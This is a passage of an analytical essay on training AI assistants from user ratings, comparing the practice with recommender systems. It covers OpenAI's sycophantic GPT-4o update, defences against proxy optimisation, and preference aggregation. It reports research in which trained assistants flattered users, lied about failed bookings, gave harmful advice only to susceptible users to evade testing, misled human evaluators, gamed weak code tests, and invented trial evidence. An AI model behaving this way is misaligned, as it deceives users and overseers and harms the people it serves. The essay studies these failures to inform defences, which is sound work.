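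The model did well on OpenAI's prepared evaluations, and the users who tried it in A/B tests liked it. None of the evaluations in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries add details missing from OpenAI's account. Engineers had made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that the winner, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. By then, the company treated the rate of return visits as an important measure. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going.

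This reporting suggests that OpenAI used return visits to choose between finished versions of the model. It doesn't show that the company trained the model to bring people back. Choosing between versions is also a form of optimisation, though a much weaker one than training. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company looks at whether users return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but people may also return because the model flatters them.

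The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on thumbs will produce more flattery, and a test that counts thumbs will show an improvement. Return visits would have been a useful independent check only if flattery had driven people away.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained publicly, and on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The users who complained were self-selected and may not have been typical, so most users may have liked HH even though it served them badly. The restored version was also too flattering; OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault.

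OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It had already said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating. But in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

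In December 2025, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), also discusses GPT-4o. According to extracts quoted by the blogger ziyunli, the model owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices had shown little improvement in science or reasoning, and some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

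Fortune (2026) reports that users had already saved GPT-4o from removal once and protested again when OpenAI set its retirement for February 2026, although only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it every day. The protesters complained, in part, that the newer model seemed cold.

### Models that single out susceptible users

HH flattered people so openly that OpenAI withdrew it within days. A model that manipulated only a few people would be harder to notice. Williams and colleagues had shown in simulations the year before that training on thumbs ratings can produce such a model.

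The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. A second language model played the users and gave each response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant on these ratings with KTO, which can learn from single thumbs, then collected new conversations and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. It also learned to say that a failed flight booking had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error and gave a thumbs-up.

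In another set of simulations, only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to give it only to them, recognising them from their background information, and behaved properly with everyone else. To see why, suppose a harmful reply gains one point of approval from a susceptible user and loses one from anyone else. Giving it to everyone lowers average approval by 0.96 points, but giving it only to the susceptible 2 per cent raises the average by 0.02, because no other user sees the reply and marks it down.

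Such a model could easily pass the kind of informal check that raised doubts about HH. If 2 per cent of people are susceptible and 20 testers try the model, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of them is susceptible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also barely distinguished the harmful models from the original model. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

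The obvious weakness is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. They included hints in the susceptible users' background information that these users were gullible, although the result held without the hints. They also admit that one setting was unrealistic, because users who followed harmful advice always had a good experience. The simulations therefore show what training can find if such users exist, but they don't measure how common such users are.

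Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent, lower-stakes study with real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can teach a model to persuade annotators that wrong answers are right. Annotators are harder to target than users in one respect, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply, while a user's messages reveal a good deal.

### Which defences have evidence

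Meta's experiment tested the simplest defence, a small weight on the risky signal. Cutting the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 left about a third of the gain in hearts and a little over a quarter of the loss in helpfulness. Safety violations were about equally common at both weights. A small weight therefore limits the damage to helpfulness, but mostly by weakening the signal's whole effect. OpenAI's account suggests a further risk, since several changes that each looked harmless were too much in combination.

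A developer could replace the weighted sum with a constraint, because in a sum, enough charm can make up for any loss of helpfulness. Suppose reply A scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 2 for charm, while reply B scores 0.8 and 4. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, B wins by 1.76 to 1.65. If the developer instead requires a helpfulness score of at least 1.2 and ranks the remaining replies by charm, A wins. Han and colleagues propose a rule like this to prevent unnecessary goodbyes, but they did not test it.

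Evidence from elsewhere suggests that firm limits can help, but how well they work depends on the measurement behind them. Facebook tried to demote harmful posts by halving their scores, but some posts scored as high as a billion, and half a billion still put them at the top. A cap on scores would have avoided that problem. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking simulation the assistant stopped lying and instead discouraged people from booking, which the filter mostly failed to recognise. Mixing in standard safety data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples.

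Combining several signals works when their errors are independent. In the likes and clicks example, combining the two worked better than using either alone, and the Facebook data support accounting for the noise in each signal. Combining signals helps much less when they share a bias. Thumbs, choices between two replies and return visits all seem to have favoured HH, so OpenAI had three signals that could be wrong in the same way.

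Evidence from recommenders supports using delayed feedback, since some changes at Facebook and YouTube looked good after weeks and bad after months, or the reverse. For assistants the evidence is sparse. OpenAI has promised to use long-term satisfaction but hasn't published results, and Han and colleagues caution that retention is much harder to predict from a reply than a heart reaction is. A delay also gives the assistant time to change the person who will rate it. A user it has talked into a false belief may still be grateful a month later, as the Claude thumbs study suggests. In theory, training on long-term approval could therefore reward manipulation more than training on immediate approval would. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm compared with shorter ones, but their training was too unstable to settle the question.

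Finally, a developer can keep a signal out of training and use it only for evaluation. Milli and colleagues did this with fact-checkers' verdicts, so the fall in misinformation was independent evidence about their weights. But the signal has to be able to detect the likely failure. The public sycophancy tests missed most of the manipulation in the simulations, and adding safety data raised the models' scores on those tests without making the models much safer. A reserved signal also gradually loses its independence if a company keeps choosing whichever version scores best on it.

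At OpenAI, the expert testers' impressions were the closest thing to a signal kept out of training. OpenAI hadn't trained the model to please them, and they noticed something that didn't show up in the thumbs ratings or the A/B tests. This is one case, and OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine.

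## Where recommending a film differs from answering a question

The case for treating a thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply like a thumbs-up on a film rests on an analogy. The argument has five premises:

1. The person who gives a rating is the authority on what it measures.
2. The system picks from a catalogue that already exists.
3. A person's ratings change what that person gets.
4. The consequences of a bad pick fall on the person who rates it, and soon.
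5. The people who rate are the people the system serves.

If all five are true, a system that learns to earn good ratings should usually serve people well. They are roughly true when Netflix recommends a film. When one of them is false for an assistant, developers have less reason to trust methods taken from recommender systems, and the warnings about those methods usually matter more.

### When the rater can't tell

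Nobody can correct a viewer who says she enjoyed a film. But a user rating an AI assistant's answer can be wrong about whether a proof is valid, a diagnosis is right or a program works, and her thumbs-up may then show only that the answer convinced her.

Paid annotators have the same difficulty. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators tended to miss factual errors in assertive replies. The researchers had one group give replies an overall score and another mark specific faults. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while a factual error had a much smaller effect. The researchers also had models answer in a cautious, uncertain tone. Annotators thought these replies contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but by the researchers' own count they contained fewer, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

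Citations can mislead people too. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on answers from AI models that search the web. Citations that supported the accompanying claim made a reply more likely to win (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations had almost the same effect (0.27). Users of *SciArena* (2025), who vote on answers about scientific literature, were more careful and clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people were less likely to choose a reply when the citations in its text didn't match its reference list. Readers can see that mismatch in the reply itself, but they have to open a source to check whether it supports a claim.

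Repeated use doesn't necessarily make people better judges. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people deliberately hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent respectively. Students in a trial run got only 47 per cent of the questions right when choosing between two options, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant against, but people often consult an assistant because they lack such knowledge.

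Training could make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong one:

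| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, with a reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. On the reading task, the trained models produced more plausible made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for the wrong answer.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the set-up may explain much of this. The reward models for the reading task never saw the text, so they could only reward answers that sounded right. The software also cut the texts so short that the model being trained lacked the information it needed in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, switched to a newer model and made some smaller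 changes, RLHF with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human evaluation. In a reply published with the critique on LessWrong, the original researchers defend withholding the text as realistic, because people with limited time can't check long sources either.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, since a competent developer wouldn't train a model on questions about a text it can't read. But a user who asks about an unfamiliar subject is much like that reward model, with only the reply to judge by. Even before RLHF, the evaluators accepted 30 to 47 per cent of the wrong outputs, so the faulty training can't have caused their difficulty in spotting errors.

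Users are still the authority on many qualities of an assistant's response, such as whether an explanation was clear or a joke was funny. And people can like an inaccurate film, just as they can like an inaccurate answer. A viewer might love a documentary that gets its history wrong. Netflix can often ignore such errors because it mainly needs to know what viewers will enjoy, but an assistant's developer can't ignore them when a user asks a factual question.

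### Writing a reply for one reader

Netflix recommends films that already exist and were made for a large audience, while an assistant writes its reply after reading what the user has said about herself and can fit it to her.

Having more options increases the largest measurement error only modestly. If errors follow a bell curve, the largest will typically be about 4 standard deviations among 17,000 films and about 4.9 among a million possible replies. Training matters more because it changes which replies the assistant writes. A recommender can promote a film with a misleadingly high score, but it can't make more films like it. If an assistant's raters overvalue some phrase, training can put that phrase into every reply, as it began to do with the goodbyes at Meta.

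Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied what happens when training rewards a model only for being convincing. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. A small model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and a larger one played a juror who initially put the chance of guilt at 10 per cent. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's estimate. Before training, it raised the estimate by 37 or 49 percentage points, depending on the model, and after training by 86. But its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

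Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in the juror's estimate, but the reward didn't distinguish them from invented evidence. The best remedy combined instructions about acceptable methods, some training on honest examples, and penalties for dishonest ones. Since the juror was a language model, the experiment doesn't show that people would have believed the invented evidence. A thumbs-up doesn't reward only persuasion, but being convincing is one way to earn it when users can't check an answer.

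Some evidence suggests that AI can use personal information to persuade people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants. GPT-4, given information about the person it was debating, was more persuasive than a human opponent without such information 64.4 per cent of the time. The comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation.

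Social platforms don't have a fixed catalogue either, because people write new posts to suit the ranking formula. Political parties and publishers on Facebook did so after 2018, but they wrote for whole audiences and took months to adjust. An assistant can adjust to one person within a conversation, which also has benefits. If no existing film suits a viewer, Netflix can't make one that evening, but an assistant can write an explanation for a nurse who is learning statistics and dislikes algebra.

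### Three people and one reward model

A recommender uses each person's ratings to learn that person's taste. A standard reward model scores replies the same way for everyone, so it has to combine people's preferences when they disagree.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each want comments on a short story, and would value four possible replies as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Carla |
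|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Encouragement | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| A rewritten opening | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| A little of each | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three judge every pair of replies and always choose the one they value more. "A little of each" wins two-thirds of its comparisons because it is everyone's second choice, while the other replies each win 44 per cent. The reward model will therefore score the mixture 0.69 points above the others on the Bradley-Terry scale. Training will then favour the mixture, although all three consider it poor and its average value is the lowest, at 3 against 4 for each of the others. The comparisons record only which reply people prefer, so they don't show that everyone's second choice is far behind the first.

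*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative. This is equivalent to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes the classic criticism that the rule can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

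The result also depends on which replies the developer compares. Suppose the model produces ten nearly identical rewritten openings instead of one, and people's opinions stay the same. Encouragement beats a rewritten opening two times out of three, so it now wins 61 per cent of its comparisons, while blunt criticism wins only 36 per cent. Halpern and colleagues regard this as a particular risk for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer.

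*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can also overrule a majority. If three people rank three replies in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, most people's favourite is A. But A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 70 per cent, so the Borda count puts B first.

In other cases, the majority's preferences outweigh those of people with more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Training on their choices makes the assistant mention the grant less often. Most users get slightly better replies, but a poorer student may miss the chance to attend university.

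A reward model's scores may not reveal such disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored the two replies about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. On data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, their method identified replies on which the two standards conflicted. Choosing replies by the low end of their range also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to harmful requests. But this caution wouldn't help Ana, Ben and Carla, since the mixture is the one reply that none of them ranks low.

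People with different preferences need different replies. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) tries to learn several reward functions for groups with different preferences, without labels showing who belongs to which group. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) instead gives the reward model a description of the context behind a preference, such as "this writer wants blunt criticism". Users can often supply that context themselves. Otherwise, the developer has to infer it from very few ratings per person. Matrix factorisation supplements a person's few ratings with those of people with similar tastes, and a reward model with terms for each user could do the same.

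Developers would also have to check that the personalisation worked. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested AI judges on whether replies used a user's history appropriately. When a reply used too little of it, the judges rated it as using too much in 26.6 per cent of cases. More fundamentally, personalisation suits matters of taste. If Ana and Ben disagree about whether a drug is safe during pregnancy, giving each of them the answer they prefer would be dangerous.

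### Harm to other people, and later harm

A viewer who picks a bad film loses two hours, and knows it by the time she rates the film. The harm from an assistant's bad answer may come later or fall on somebody else. For example, a security flaw in an assistant's code may expose customers' data a year after the programmer accepted the code.

Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which the assistant confidently judged people it knew only from the user's account, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic". Some users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later reported that the conflict had escalated or that the other person had blocked them. The other person couldn't rate the draft. If a reply pleases a user but hurts her sister three times as much, the user will still rate it above a reply that does neither.

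The premise isn't true of all recommenders either. A feed that spreads false political stories can affect people who never open it, and a harmful change to a feed can look good for the first few weeks. Assistant developers can borrow the platforms' remedies, such as long experiments and fact-checking, but checking is harder for them in one respect. A fact-checker can review a single post that a million people may see, whereas an assistant might word the same bad advice differently for each of a million people.

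### Judging on someone else's behalf

On Netflix, the member who rates a film also gets the recommendations. Annotators judge an AI assistant's replies to questions that other people asked, so the developer needs to know how well annotators can judge what those people would like.

In *Standing in Your Shoes*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2021) tested this with films. Sixteen people rated 15 films they had seen and gave a reason for each rating. They then said how much they liked films that six recommenders had picked for them. Nineteen outsiders studied the earlier ratings and reasons and guessed what each person would say about the recommended films.

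The outsiders' guesses look reasonable until one compares them with a very simple strategy. The right-hand column shows how somebody would have done by guessing four stars every time, based on the spread of ratings that the users gave:

| | Outsiders | Always guessing four stars |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 32.9% | 31.4% |
| Within one star | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| Right about whether the person liked the film | 62.1% | 50.3% |

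The outsiders could tell to some extent whether a person would like a film, but otherwise they did little better than the constant guess. They were particularly poor at recognising films the person would dislike. On whether a person would like a film, they agreed with each other 68 per cent of the time and with the person 62 per cent of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that users would agree with annotators because the annotators agree with one another.

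Yet the outsiders were good at judging the recommenders. Lu and colleagues ranked the six systems by the users' own ratings and again by the outsiders' guesses. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.77, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The usual method, which tests systems on films people have already seen and rated, produced a correlation of only 0.28. Mistakes about individual films partly cancel out when averaged, so outsiders can help identify the better system without knowing any one person's taste well. The study was small, and most of the users were keen on films.

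This suggests that annotators may be better at choosing between two versions of an assistant than at deciding what a particular user would want. They usually know less about the user than Lu's outsiders did, often only what is in the prompt. But a prompt states what the person wants far more directly than a list of favourite films does. An outsider may also be the better rater when the user can't judge the answer herself. For example, a pharmacist can check advice about combining two medicines much more reliably than the patient who asked for it.

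### What assistants make easier

Netflix can't find out what a viewer would have thought of a different film on the same evening. An assistant's developer can show the same person two replies to the same prompt, which avoids several of the problems with single ratings. The comparison doesn't help if both replies contain the same mistake, or if the rater can't tell which one is right.

Users can also explain what went wrong, and many do in their next message. Some who regretted sending a message the assistant had drafted said things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". A developer can learn from such a remark that the draft didn't sound like the user and that she had wanted to handle the matter differently. An assistant can also ask before it answers, for example, whether a user wants comments on her story's plot or only on its grammar.

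Written feedback has some of the same weaknesses as a thumbs rating. Users can only complain about problems they notice. Sharma and colleagues could identify regret only if the user voiced it in the same conversation. Users who never came back to say how things turned out, or who started a new chat, left no such evidence.

The biggest advantage for developers of AI assistants is that they can check some answers without asking anyone for an opinion. A program can test whether code produces the right output, but not whether a film is enjoyable. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

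The check has to be thorough, though. For most of their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34, because their evaluators tended to rely on a few simple tests of their own. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but often failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, though Chandna and colleagues note that the software's limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Even so, the example shows that a weak check can have the same fault as a careless rater.

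Automatic checks also measure only part of what people want. A program can pass all its tests and still be impossible for a colleague to maintain. An assistant can calculate a tax bill correctly from the figures the user gave, but miss that the user forgot to mention a second job.

### A poem, a tax question and a quarrel

How much developers can borrow from recommenders depends on the task. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to write a short poem about her garden for her own pleasure, to tell her whether she can deduct the cost of a home office from her taxes, and to advise her about a quarrel with her sister over a cancelled holiday.

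| | Poem | Tax question | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she the authority? | Yes | On whether the answer is clear, but not on the law | On her own feelings, but not on her sister's |
| How could a reply win her approval? | By suiting her taste | By being right, or by sounding confident | By helping her, or by taking her side |
| Should her ratings personalise it? | Yes | The explanation, but not the answer | The tone, but not the verdict |
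| Who bears the consequences, and when? | She does, at once | She does, perhaps years later | She and her sister, over months |
| Could an outsider judge for her? | Not very well | Yes, if the outsider knows tax law | Partly, but with only her side of the story |

The poem is the most like a film. If she likes it, it is a good poem for her, so recommender engineers' methods for learning individual taste should apply almost unchanged. She could compare two drafts in a minute, and her choice would be more informative than a thumbs-up on one. The main danger is that a shared reward model may lead the assistant to write inoffensive poems that nobody loves. Feedback should be relatively plentiful, since Han and colleagues found that users give hearts to responses that help with personal writing. A developer who trains one model on all hearts together would therefore need to keep the preference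 for charming poems from affecting the assistant's other answers.

For the tax question, her thumb is useful evidence about whether the explanation was clear, but the developer needs a tax expert or a program that can apply the rules to her figures to find out whether the answer was right. The developer could sensibly reject answers that fail this check and use ratings only to choose among the rest. The recommenders' lessons about missing ratings still apply. Waiting for delayed feedback would help less than it does with films, because she may never learn that the deduction was invalid if the tax office doesn't examine her return. In the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, participants who likewise didn't see the correct answers relied on a consistently wrong assistant at least as much as on an accurate one.

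The warnings from recommender systems matter most when a user asks the assistant about a quarrel, such as one with her sister. Flattering her can raise both engagement and approval, and the harm may take months to appear. Her ratings can reasonably influence how much sympathy the assistant offers before its advice. If they also influence its judgment of who was at fault, it may tell each sister that the other was to blame, and both might give the reply a thumbs-up. A developer could test for this without collecting ratings by describing the same quarrel from each side and comparing the assistant's verdicts.
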